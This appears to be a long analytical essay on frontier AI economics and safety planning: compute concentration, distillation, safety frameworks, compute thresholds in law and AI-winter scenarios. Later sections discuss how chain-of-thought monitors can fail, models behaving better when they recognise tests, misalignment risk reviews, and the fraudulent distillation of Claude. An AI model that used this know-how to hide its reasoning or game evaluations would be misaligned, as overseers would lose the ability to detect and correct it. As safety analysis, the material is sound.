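Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic alone to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He argues that they can pay more for each chip because they earn more from it than anyone else. A megawatt of compute typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers.

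According to Dylan Patel, developers use only about 40% of their compute to serve customers. Revenue of $50 million per megawatt used for customers therefore averages about $20 million per megawatt across all their compute. That is 1.3 to 2 times the cost, which is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, in which a dollar of compute supported $1.72 of revenue.

He estimates that the two companies will take about 30% of the capacity the world adds in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, based on contracts they have already signed. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, for a total of about 200. If their recent growth continued, the two companies would reach 100 gigawatts between them, but they would need 70% to 80% of the 2028 additions to do so.

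Simple arithmetic is enough to check these figures. If the two companies started 2026 with 4 gigawatts and take 30%, 45% and 75% of the capacity added in 2026, 2027 and 2028, they end 2028 with 88 gigawatts, or 44% of the world's total. Newer chips do more work per watt, though, and most of the two companies' chips would be new. If each year's chips are 1.5 times as efficient as the last, the companies' share of computing power is 55%. That share falls to 39% if they take only 45% of the additions in 2028, as in 2027.

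The forecast therefore depends heavily on what happens in 2028, and few contracts for that year can be certain yet. Dylan Patel himself calls 100 gigawatts a very aggressive goal. He thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to reach it, and he doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much. In Epoch AI's simpler projection, the two companies' compute grows a third faster each year than the world's and passes half of the world total in 2029 or early 2030.

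Other forces favour the largest developers. Dwarkesh Patel points out that a developer pays once to teach a model a skill and can sell that skill to any number of users. If future models learn from the work they do, the most widely used one will learn the most.

In the race model, fewer competitors usually means less danger. But CNAS points out that a government may lose its power over an AI company that becomes too big to fail. It also warns that spreading the industry across more companies would make it harder to control access to powerful AI or agree on safety practices.

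### Renting from rivals

Companies that compete to build the best model also sell each other computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, which had been using those chips for its own models. Forlini reports that later agreements raised the potential total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

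SpaceX can rent chips to Anthropic and still develop its own AI. Epoch AI estimates that it still had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for its own use in mid-2026, nearly twice what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. But its own researchers can't use the chips it rents out. If Anthropic can earn more from a chip than SpaceXAI can, SpaceX makes more money by renting the chip to its rival than by using it to compete. A developer can in this way turn an early lead in revenue into a lead in compute.

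SpaceX could charge a high price because it had built data centres before it had customers for them, so it had chips available when others were short. Most cloud companies must first sign a customer and then borrow against that contract. Google owns the world's largest fleet, but it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent, roughly three times the typical price of a long contract in August 2025. Part of the difference comes from the general rise in rental prices and the higher price of short contracts. Dylan Patel considers SpaceX and Meta the only plausible candidates for third place, because both are building large amounts of compute that they can use or sell.

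Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, compete with it and resell its models. Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of the gross profit on those sales. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first, or learn about its plans from its compute orders.

Anthropic protects itself in two ways. Over several years it built software that moves work among four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so that it doesn't depend on one supplier. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and run data centres for it. Rent on the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest, according to Forlini. The programme gives Anthropic more control but ties it more closely to the bet on scaling.

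These ties reduce what the race model calls enmity. Google gains when Anthropic succeeds, so it has less reason to take risks to beat Anthropic. But the ties also let a supplier slow a rival by withholding chips, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

### How followers keep up with less

Most leading Chinese developers have far less compute than Anthropic, but Dylan Patel thinks the difference has not mattered much so far. He estimates that they have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Less than 10% of new AI data-centre capacity is going to China, partly because of US export controls.

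He says this is because the final training run takes only a small part of a developer's compute. Anthropic pretrained Mythos with less than 200 megawatts for about two months, he says, and used most of its other chips to run experiments and serve customers. A follower with 200 megawatts could in principle do a run of that size, but it would have few chips left for finding out which methods work, so it would have to learn that from others.

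One way for a follower to catch up with a leading developer is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. When a model learns by trial and error and succeeds once in a hundred attempts, its developer pays for 99 failures to get one good solution. A follower can buy that solution from the stronger model's developer and train its own model on every token in it. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared the two methods by training an existing model with 32 billion parameters in two ways, once with large-scale reinforcement learning and once on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. The first version solved 47% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6%.

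DeepSeek owned both models in that experiment, but followers can do the same with a competitor's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three developers' models improved as a result.

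Distillation also means that a leader loses much less of its lead when it spends extra time on testing. A follower that learns mainly from the leader's released models can't start until the leader releases them, whereas one that works independently catches up during every month of extra testing. This argument does not apply to a rival of equal strength.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its developer can't charge much of a premium. Dylan Patel says a company can download the Chinese model Kimi, run it on rented chips and earn more than the $10 million to $15 million that a megawatt costs. The leading developers still earn far more per megawatt than anyone else, as much as $50 million in Anthropic's case, which suggests that customers pay a large premium for the best models. The size of that premium is unclear because Patel gives no revenue figure for Kimi and models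 differ in how much compute they need to produce an answer.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by a fairly short time. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The lag may be different for other kinds of work.

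### When the gap closes and when it grows

Whether followers catch up depends on how people measure the gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that increases its spending every year with a follower that spends a fixed amount. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the two developers' results eventually become equal, and "mighty" if a gap remains.

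Large differences in compute produce small differences in loss. Suppose both developers start with a loss 0.228 above the floor, which is what the published Chinchilla formula predicts for 10²⁴ FLOP. Better chips and methods multiply each developer's effective compute by 4.5 a year, and the frontier developer also increases its spending 3.5-fold. With the formula's exponent of 0.15, the gap develops as follows.

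| Years | Follower's loss above the floor | Frontier developer's | Gap in loss | Gap in compute, in tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.149 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 5.4 |

The gap in loss grows for about three years and then shrinks, because both developers are approaching the same floor. The values in the last column keep growing. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, the frontier developer's lead on that index also keeps growing.

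Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure with an upper limit, such as an exam score, is meek as long as more compute never lowers it. With some conditions on the shape of the curve, a measure with no limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task a model can complete grows faster than that, so the frontier developer keeps its lead on this measure.

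Two models can look close on short tasks and far apart on long ones. Suppose a follower's model gets 99% of steps right and a leader's gets 99.99%. On a test of single steps, they score less than one percentage point apart. On a 100-step job where any mistake means failure, the follower's model succeeds 37% of the time and the leader's 99%. A programmer who checks the work after every step may be happy with the follower's cheaper model, while one who wants to hand over the whole job will pay more for the leader's.

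The result holds in the long run, which the table shows can be more than three years away. That delay matters to a company with bills due next year. The result also assumes that followers benefit as much from new methods as leaders do. If the best methods work mainly at large scale, as the same MIT group's study of past algorithms suggests, followers will take longer to catch up. If leaders keep their best methods secret, the gap may persist even on a test with a maximum score.

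Once a cheap model can do a job well enough, customers have less reason to pay for an expensive one, so the value of a frontier model keeps shifting towards harder work. A developer with large compute bills must therefore keep releasing models that can do something the cheap ones can't.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Several developers have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about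 to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. TIME reported that under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

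The argument for these clauses is the one Anthropic gives for staying at the frontier, that a careful company achieves little by holding back alone. But when several companies have similar clauses, one company's careless release can allow all the others to relax their safeguards. Companies also have to judge their rivals' safeguards from outside, when they would benefit from finding them inadequate. The clauses are evidence that competition has changed what developers promise, but they don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has used one to lower a safeguard.

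The evidence about testing is more direct. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. People familiar with the matter said testers had six months for GPT-4, and one person who had tested it said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain some of the reduction, but outside experts still need time with the model to look for unforeseen dangers.

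### Models that developers held back

Developers have also chosen to delay releases. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, after publicly available models had caught up. By then OpenAI had the best-known chatbot in the world, so Anthropic probably lost a lot of sales by waiting, though nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold.

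In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model had found so many unknown security holes in software. Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI had not released its model Astra or even deployed it widely inside the company, that it had stopped training for two weeks, and that Anthropic was holding back another model. OpenAI has since released Astra.

Commercial pressure therefore doesn't force developers to release every model as soon as it is ready. But the Mythos case fits the race model quite well, because a developer that is ahead can be cautious. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that began that month, so its existing models were already bringing in plenty of money. A harder test would be a dangerous model that its developer needed to release to keep its customers.

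Developers can also have selfish reasons to hold a model back. Dylan Patel expects them to use a growing share of their compute for research instead of for customers, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more inside the company than outside it. A developer could then keep its best model to itself for six months and gain an advantage over its rivals. CNAS warns that internal use may hinder transparency and create risks that governments find difficult to manage. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but it may not slow the race at all if the developer's own researchers are using the model.

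## What safety plans assume about scaling

A developer can hold back a dangerous model only if somebody notices in time that it is dangerous. Governments mostly look at how much compute went into training, companies run tests, and alignment researchers prepare for models built like today's. All three rely on some part of the scaling bet, often without saying so.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its strictest requirements only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

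Neither number measures danger. Training compute appealed to legislators because nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer can calculate the training compute in advance from the size of the model and dataset, or from the number of chips and hours. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that a threshold lets regulators pick out a handful of uncertain and powerful systems and leave most of the industry alone. This works if the most dangerous models have the biggest training runs.

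In 2023, the strongest models were probably the ones trained with the most compute. But McCandlish disclosed in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report with a new model only if that model is above 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the strongest models in the world may not need one.

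As training methods improve, models below any fixed compute threshold also become more capable. If efficiency triples every year, 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP did in 2023. Both laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but they treat every operation as equal, even though o3's reasoning training raised its capability more than GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run did.

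Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, adds very little to a model's training compute. DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 such examples started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that pretraining took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them added 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02%. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, close to o1's 74%. Its training compute was about a third of the amount that triggers the EU's presumption. The AI Act's preamble counts compute that a developer uses to generate training data, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the stronger model.

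### A small model with a large inference budget

Neither threshold covers what happens after training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would have 91 billion parameters under the 20-to-1 recipe, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 1.8×10¹⁴ FLOP. Somebody could let the model make 10,000 attempts at each question and use a program to recognise a right answer.

Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Ten thousand attempts increase inference compute tenfold four times, which is equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times the pretraining compute. The model would then perform like one trained with between 8×10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. The low end is eight times the EU threshold but below California's. Ord's own example uses 10²⁷ FLOP.

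Each answer now takes 1.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 75 minutes on one H100 running at 40% of its top speed. That is far too much compute for a chatbot. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could answer in one attempt with about a three-hundredth of the compute, and the savings would make up for the larger training run after roughly 550 million hard questions. But someone who wants to break into one company's network may need only a thousand answers, which would take less than 0.2% of the compute used to train the small model.

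This is close to the most favourable case. Answers to many questions can't be checked automatically, and gains from inference compute often level off after a few tenfold increases. But developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

Ord would keep the thresholds, because big models also gain from longer reasoning and the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute. Regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the boundary less clear. They could also judge models by their capabilities when tested with a realistic inference budget. The AI Act lets the Commission do that, but California's law has no such provision.

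Models that developers never release are harder to regulate. On Ord's reading, the AI Act requires oversight only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. In July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally.

### What prompts a company to test

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The first versions at the three leading developers tied the timing of tests to effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute has been growing roughly 10- to 30-fold a year, which gives the intervals in the table.

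| Company | First trigger | Time to reach it at recent growth | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold growth in effective compute | 2.4–3.6 months | A plausible chance of reaching a listed capability (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth, or three months | 4.9–7.2 months | A report on risk every three to six months (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold growth, or three months of fine-tuning | 6.3–9.3 months | Early-warning tests with an alert level (September 2025) |

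The early triggers relied on the assumption that danger rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, so that a test at every doubling or quadrupling would detect the increase. Later triggers depend less on scaling laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use measured or expected capability, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, mainly schedules assessments by date. There is a good argument for scheduling them this way, because a company's risk depends on everything it runs internally and how it uses those systems. METR (2026) also prefers regular assessments of a whole company to tests tied to the release of one model.

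All three still need time between the warning and the danger. Google DeepMind sets its alert level low enough that a model should not go from there to the critical level before the next round of tests. If a company expects that step to take six months and needs four months to build the safeguards, it has two months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the step takes three months and the safeguards are a month late.

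METR found a change of about that size at Anthropic. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee in December that Anthropic broadly agrees with the finding. The frameworks therefore depend on progress continuing at a speed the company has planned for.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused parts of the development of Astra after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI classified the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #181*. That is the top level of OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework worked in that it delayed OpenAI's most important model, but it took effect only when the model already had the cybersecurity ability.

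### When models outgrow the tests

A capability trigger works only if the developer's tests can detect the capability. When METR reviewed the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, models were already scoring at the top of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

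In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the past trend and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, so it was relying on the regularity of scaling in place of a measurement.

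In November, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But it published the review sixteen weeks after the date the assessment covered, and at its recent speed Anthropic makes about as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

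Testers can write harder tasks, but a task that would take a skilled person a month is slow to write and check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Prosaic alignment

Technical safety researchers also bet on scaling early. In the 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if developers reached human-level AI by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamental about how intelligence works. Christiano, who soon afterwards helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, called this "prosaic" AI. Aligning it means making it do what people want.

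Christiano claimed only that AI might arrive this way. If it did, it could come soon, and building it might not teach anyone how to make it safe. Researchers could also start working on safety now by experimenting on small versions of such systems, which they can't do for a design nobody has invented. Even failure would be useful, because good evidence that nobody could align these systems would give companies and governments a strong reason to agree not to build them.

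Today's frontier models are much like the kind of system the essay described. The essay also left the field focused on one approach. Most alignment experiments now use large language models, so their findings apply most directly to systems trained in the same way.

In iterated distillation and amplification, one of Christiano's later proposals, a developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers than it could immediately. The developer then trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats the process. The hope for safety is that a slow, amplified version of a model people already trust can supervise its successor.

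Ord explains that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a loop of this kind. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 when it searched ahead, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the trained network still played at 3,055, a professional level. Ord points out that the same loop could make AI far more capable very quickly, and that no developer had publicly made it work for language models by October 2025. A supervisor judging honesty also lacks a signal as clear as the result of a Go game.

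### Methods that need models like today's

**Training from human feedback** requires people who can score a system's outputs and a system that learns from those scores. Bengio and colleagues note that people's ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or wrong in systematic ways. They also describe an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, a result nobody could have derived from the training objective. Developers find out how training on one task affects behavior on others by trying it, and the results may not apply to a system that learns differently.

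Scaling makes training on human ratings less reliable, even if the kind of model stays the same, because more capable models produce more work that people can't check. An evaluator who can't follow a 200-page proof, for example, can only rate how convincing it looks, and so may reward a proof that is wrong.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the transformer having a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought with more steps than there are layers has to pass through the words the model writes, and monitors can read those words and sometimes catch it planning something it shouldn't. But one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits, while an internal state of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 160,000 bits. A network that passed such states directly from step to step might reason better, but monitors would have no written reasoning to read.

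Developers can undermine the method without changing the network. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that this kind of grading pressure had been applied to its models' reasoning, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the exposure as "quite a lot". Such mistakes can have a larger effect when developers use more reinforcement learning.

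Plans to have AI do alignment research depend most on scaling. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years and then use large amounts of compute to run it. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but Anthropic already uses its models for part of its safety research. These plans need a period in which models are good enough to help but still weak enough for people to check their work. Gradual scaling would provide one, though nobody knows how long it would last.

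It also needs models to become good at alignment research about as early as they become good at making AI more capable. That is doubtful, because a developer can automatically measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but often not whether it makes a model more honest. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, and alignment research requires these choices.

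### How much rests on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the most detailed public case that a developer's current models are safe enough. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do serious harm unnoticed. It later claims that unknown severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because earlier Anthropic models did not seem to have it, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

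Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples withheld from the public version.

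The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review's conclusion also fits METR's earlier work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR also worried that the model behaved better when it recognised a test.

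If the scaling bet succeeds, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of having that ability, a 10% chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it does. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model is 80% likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 4%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the developer would have to make the product of the other two probabilities 40 times smaller, for example by cutting the chance of misalignment to 2.5% and the chance that safeguards fail to 5%.

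Those factors could easily get worse instead. A more capable model is better at recognising tests and hiding what it is doing, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Such a change would also undercut the argument from earlier models. Safeguards may improve with scale, because more capable models can also help to monitor each other. But while Anthropic considers safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, it considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, which is when they would matter most.

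Safeguards can fail for ordinary reasons too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report.

The company also cannot say when limited capability will stop protecting it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead, because AI that speeds up AI research might suddenly produce far more capable systems. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them.

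## What happens to safety planning if the bet is wrong

Anthropic's case that its models are safe rests largely on what they can't yet do, so the company needs a fairly good idea of when that will change. Governments and outside researchers rely on similar expectations. They could be wrong in four ways:

- Capability levels off even though compute keeps growing (a plateau).
- Compute stops growing because chips, power or money run out (a squeeze).
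- A different method overtakes today's models.
- Capability arrives sooner than people planned for.

If AI capabilities arrived earlier than expected, anyone who had bet on scaling would do very well commercially, but safety plans would still fail because they are based on slower progress.

Governments tend to sort possible AI futures by speed of progress alone. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Bengio and colleagues adopted these scenarios and treat all four as plausible.

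| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What leads there | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Diminishing returns, too little compute, a fall in investment or no major new algorithms | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that is poor at learning new skills | Scaling brings smaller gains, and investors and suppliers hold it back | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
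| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long digital tasks | Larger training runs, better reasoning and new algorithms | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive work and learns on the job | Faster scaling, breakthroughs and AI's own help with AI development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The paper's stall scenario, published in February 2026, already seems to set AI's abilities too low. It describes AI that loses coherence over long, complex tasks, but an AI system has since solved a mathematical problem after working on it for 88 hours. If progress stopped today, AI would still be much more capable than the scenario describes.

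The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The cause of a slowdown matters for safety planning too, because new money could end a squeeze but would do little about a plateau. A new method could end a stall and make progress accelerate within a year or two.

| | Plateau | Squeeze | New method | Early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
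| Warning time | Longer | Longer, but perhaps not at first | Possibly very little | Shorter |
| Compute thresholds in law | Catch harmless growth and miss cheap copies | Go out of date as efficiency improves | May miss the first dangerous model | Catch large models, but duties may come too late |
| Company triggers | Rarely apply to new models | Work if companies keep their testers | Tests may not suit the new system | Leave too little time for safeguards |
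| Existing safety techniques | Still apply | Still apply | Many may not | Apply, with less time to improve them |
| Funding for safety | Fades with public concern | Falls with AI shares | Goes mostly to work on language models | Plentiful, but slow to produce results |
| Developers' incentives | Compete on price and products | Find revenue and cut costs | Keep the method secret and scale it fast | Use the best models internally |

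Most of these entries are conjecture, because the industry has not yet been through a plateau, a squeeze or a change of method at its current size.

### If models stop improving

A plateau in AI capabilities seems like the safest outcome, because researchers could study the same kind of model for years and developers could rely for longer on their models being too limited to cause serious harm.

If the best models stopped improving, other developers would still catch up, because researchers could keep finding ways to match them with less compute. Bengio and colleagues write that, at the top of the current range of estimates, developers could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030.

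Training a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 70 million hours at 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That would cost roughly $310 million at the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would reduce the cost to $3.1 million and the compute to 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

If efficiency gains continued after the best models stalled, an ability that only a few companies had in 2026, such as finding large numbers of unknown security holes, could spread to hundreds of groups by 2030. Compute thresholds would not cover most of these groups, but they would still cover the leaders' ever larger training runs, which would be no more dangerous than the previous ones. Researchers have measured the efficiency gains, though not very precisely, and the assumption that they would continue after a stall is a guess.

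*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a plateau scenario in which American investment stalls while smaller, cheaper models spread and run locally. The paper treats this as an opportunity for Europe, and it may well be one. But a developer that can cut off a customer for misusing a model on its servers can't do so once the customer has a copy.

### If the money runs out

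Slower growth in compute would slow the leading developers. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time needed to reach a given level of capability. The forum post *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's warning that, if past trends continued, the biggest training run would cost $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, Kokotajlo expects progress to taper off, and general AI could take much longer to arrive.

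A crash in share prices is different from the bet on scaling failing, and it could come years earlier. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that a crash could happen while AI kept improving, because investors have backed futures that can't all come true. Some are paying for a few giant data-centre hubs to serve the whole world, and others for computing capacity in every country. Leicht adds that most of the money for the next few years of construction is already committed. If that is right, a crash would immediately damage the credibility of people who warn about AI but slow AI only later, so safety advocates could have less influence for a year or two without gaining any time.

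Leicht's evidence for the loss of credibility is mostly personal experience, such as policymakers asking whether GPT-5 had been a flop. Leicht advises people whose case relied on very fast progress to keep quiet after a crash and return when interest revives. That might protect their reputations, but officials would lose their best-informed advisers just when they were most tempted to ignore the subject, even though Leicht expects the models to keep improving.

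Money for independent safety research could shrink too, because many of its donors have wealth that rises and falls with AI shares. A donor with 70% of their wealth in AI shares would lose 42% of that wealth if the shares fell by 60%. If a bust halved the number of safety researchers but doubled the time until dangerous AI arrived, the total amount of safety work done before then would be the same as without the bust. The extra years would still help with work that more staff can't speed up much, such as long studies and treaties.

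Inside companies, safety teams would compete for money with teams that bring in revenue. Safety work that customers value, such as making models reliable, would probably survive better than research on future systems. This is conjecture, because frontier developers have not yet been through a bust. But OpenAI dissolved its long-term alignment team in 2024, when money was plentiful, so such teams would hardly be secure in a bust.

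Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that a bust would push American AI companies into layoffs, higher prices and defence contracts. The article assumes that language models had plateaued, which the results of 2026 contradict, but a bust could have other causes. The turn to defence is plausible because the Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and governments can keep spending when private customers cut back. More military work would probably also mean more secrecy, and so less outside scrutiny. The article also predicts that cheap Chinese open models would take over the markets that American companies abandon, and that AI rules would diverge further between countries.

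Higher prices are less certain, because a bust would leave many chips idle. AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that the world's computing capacity tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If chip rents fell from $4.50 an hour to $1.50, about what a long contract cost in August 2025, the $310 million training run would cost about $104 million. Both university safety researchers and companies with no safety policy could then afford larger experiments.

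How far rents fell would depend on who had to sell. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They could afford to keep idle chips or find other uses for them, but smaller owners with large debts could not.

### Compute overhang

A new method could run on data centres that already exist. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, uses the term for hardware that is already in place when somebody finds algorithms that get far more out of it. A developer could then immediately train a much larger model or run a great many copies of a small one.

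The size of the jump depends largely on how small the first convincing experiment is. Suppose a developer runs the new method on a million H100 equivalents for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had more computing capacity than that at the end of 2025. Each H100 can in theory do 1.979×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If the new method achieves a fifth of that, because nobody has tuned it yet, the run uses about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4's training. The table compares this run with 30-day experiments on the same chips.

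| Chips in the first convincing experiment | Compute used (FLOP) | Immediate increase available | Time to grow that much at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
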